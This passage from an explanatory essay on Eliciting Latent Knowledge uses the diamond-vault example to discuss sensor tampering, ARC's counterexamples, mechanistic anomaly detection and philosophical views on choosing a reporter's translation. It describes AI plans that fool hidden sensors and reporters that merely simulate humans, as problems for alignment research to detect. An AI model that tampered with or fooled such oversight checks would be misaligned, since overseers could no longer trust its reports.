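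Readers noticed that a plan could fool the hidden sensors by accident. If two cameras point at the same pedestal, a screen in front of the pedestal or a fake diamond fools both. A human thief might also fool every sensor on purpose. Wentworth suggests looking for details the thief doesn't know, such as a tiny flaw in the diamond that disappears from the picture when the screen goes up. That won't work if the thief can copy the picture from the real diamond or put up the screen before anyone films the diamond.

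The check also loses value each time it raises an alarm, because engineers who keep changing the system until the alarms stop may end up with one that fools the hidden sensors too. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* gives counterexamples to each of several related ideas. It traces these ideas to the hopes that extra sensors or experiments would expose tampering and that hidden tampering resembles tampering people can see.

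Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* also aims to avoid a full translation, but its method does look inside the predictor. You first find out why the predictor forecasts a steady picture of the diamond on ordinary runs. In a predictor that models physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. On a new run, you ask whether the same explanation applies. If a robber swaps the diamond for a copy between two frames of the video, the picture stays the same because the robber made a good copy, so the original explanation does not apply, even if the copy is perfect down to the last atom.

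This method should raise an alarm about the ten-year plan as well, without anyone having to decide whether it is still the same diamond. But the Alignment Research Center had not yet found an adequate definition of an explanation, and any definition will have to say when two explanations count as the same. If someone changes the light bulb in the vault, different light reaches the camera, but nobody would want an alarm. (The points about the ten-year plan and the light bulb are inferences.)

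### What should a reporter do when translations disagree?

Quine's followers would say that there is no fact about whether the predictor thinks the owners have lost their diamond. On this view, the reporter's designers should pick a translation, publish it and stick to it, and owners who call it wrong are asking for a different convention. This is reasonable for A and B. But Quine thought that indeterminacy could extend to ordinary talk about physical objects. If so, a translation on which a stolen diamond counts as safe might be as good as any other, and it is hard to imagine the owners accepting it.

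Davidson's comparison with temperature scales suggests that the reporter should give answers that people can convert from one translation to another. For example, it could report that the stone on the pedestal has the same shape as before but none of its original atoms, and the owners could work out both A's answer and B's from that. This is probably the best policy whenever the translations agree on a more detailed description. It helps less when an insurance company has to decide whether to pay for a lost diamond.

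People who think natural concepts fix the answer would have the reporter look for a single best translation. They might train several reporters separately and expect the good ones to converge. If this view is right, nobody has to define "diamond" for the machine. But the theorem about natural latents gives its weakest guarantee on runs where a thief has removed the evidence. The most natural concept may also not be the one people care about. H₂O is a very natural concept, but a reporter that restricted "water" to H₂O would mislead people who also use the word for the moonshine they have locked up.

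A more practical approach is to insist on determinate answers only where a mistake would be very harmful. One way is to compare several reporters, as in the proposal for extending human concepts, and reject any plan on which they disagree. In the vault, rejecting a few harmless plans does not endanger the diamond. However, the trained reporters are only a sample of the acceptable translations. They may all be human simulators, so the approach still depends on finding constraints that exclude those.

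It also works badly for questions about manipulation, which may have no determinate answer and where a mistake could do great harm. If people avoided every conversation that a reporter classed as manipulative, they might miss many arguments that would have changed their minds for good reasons.
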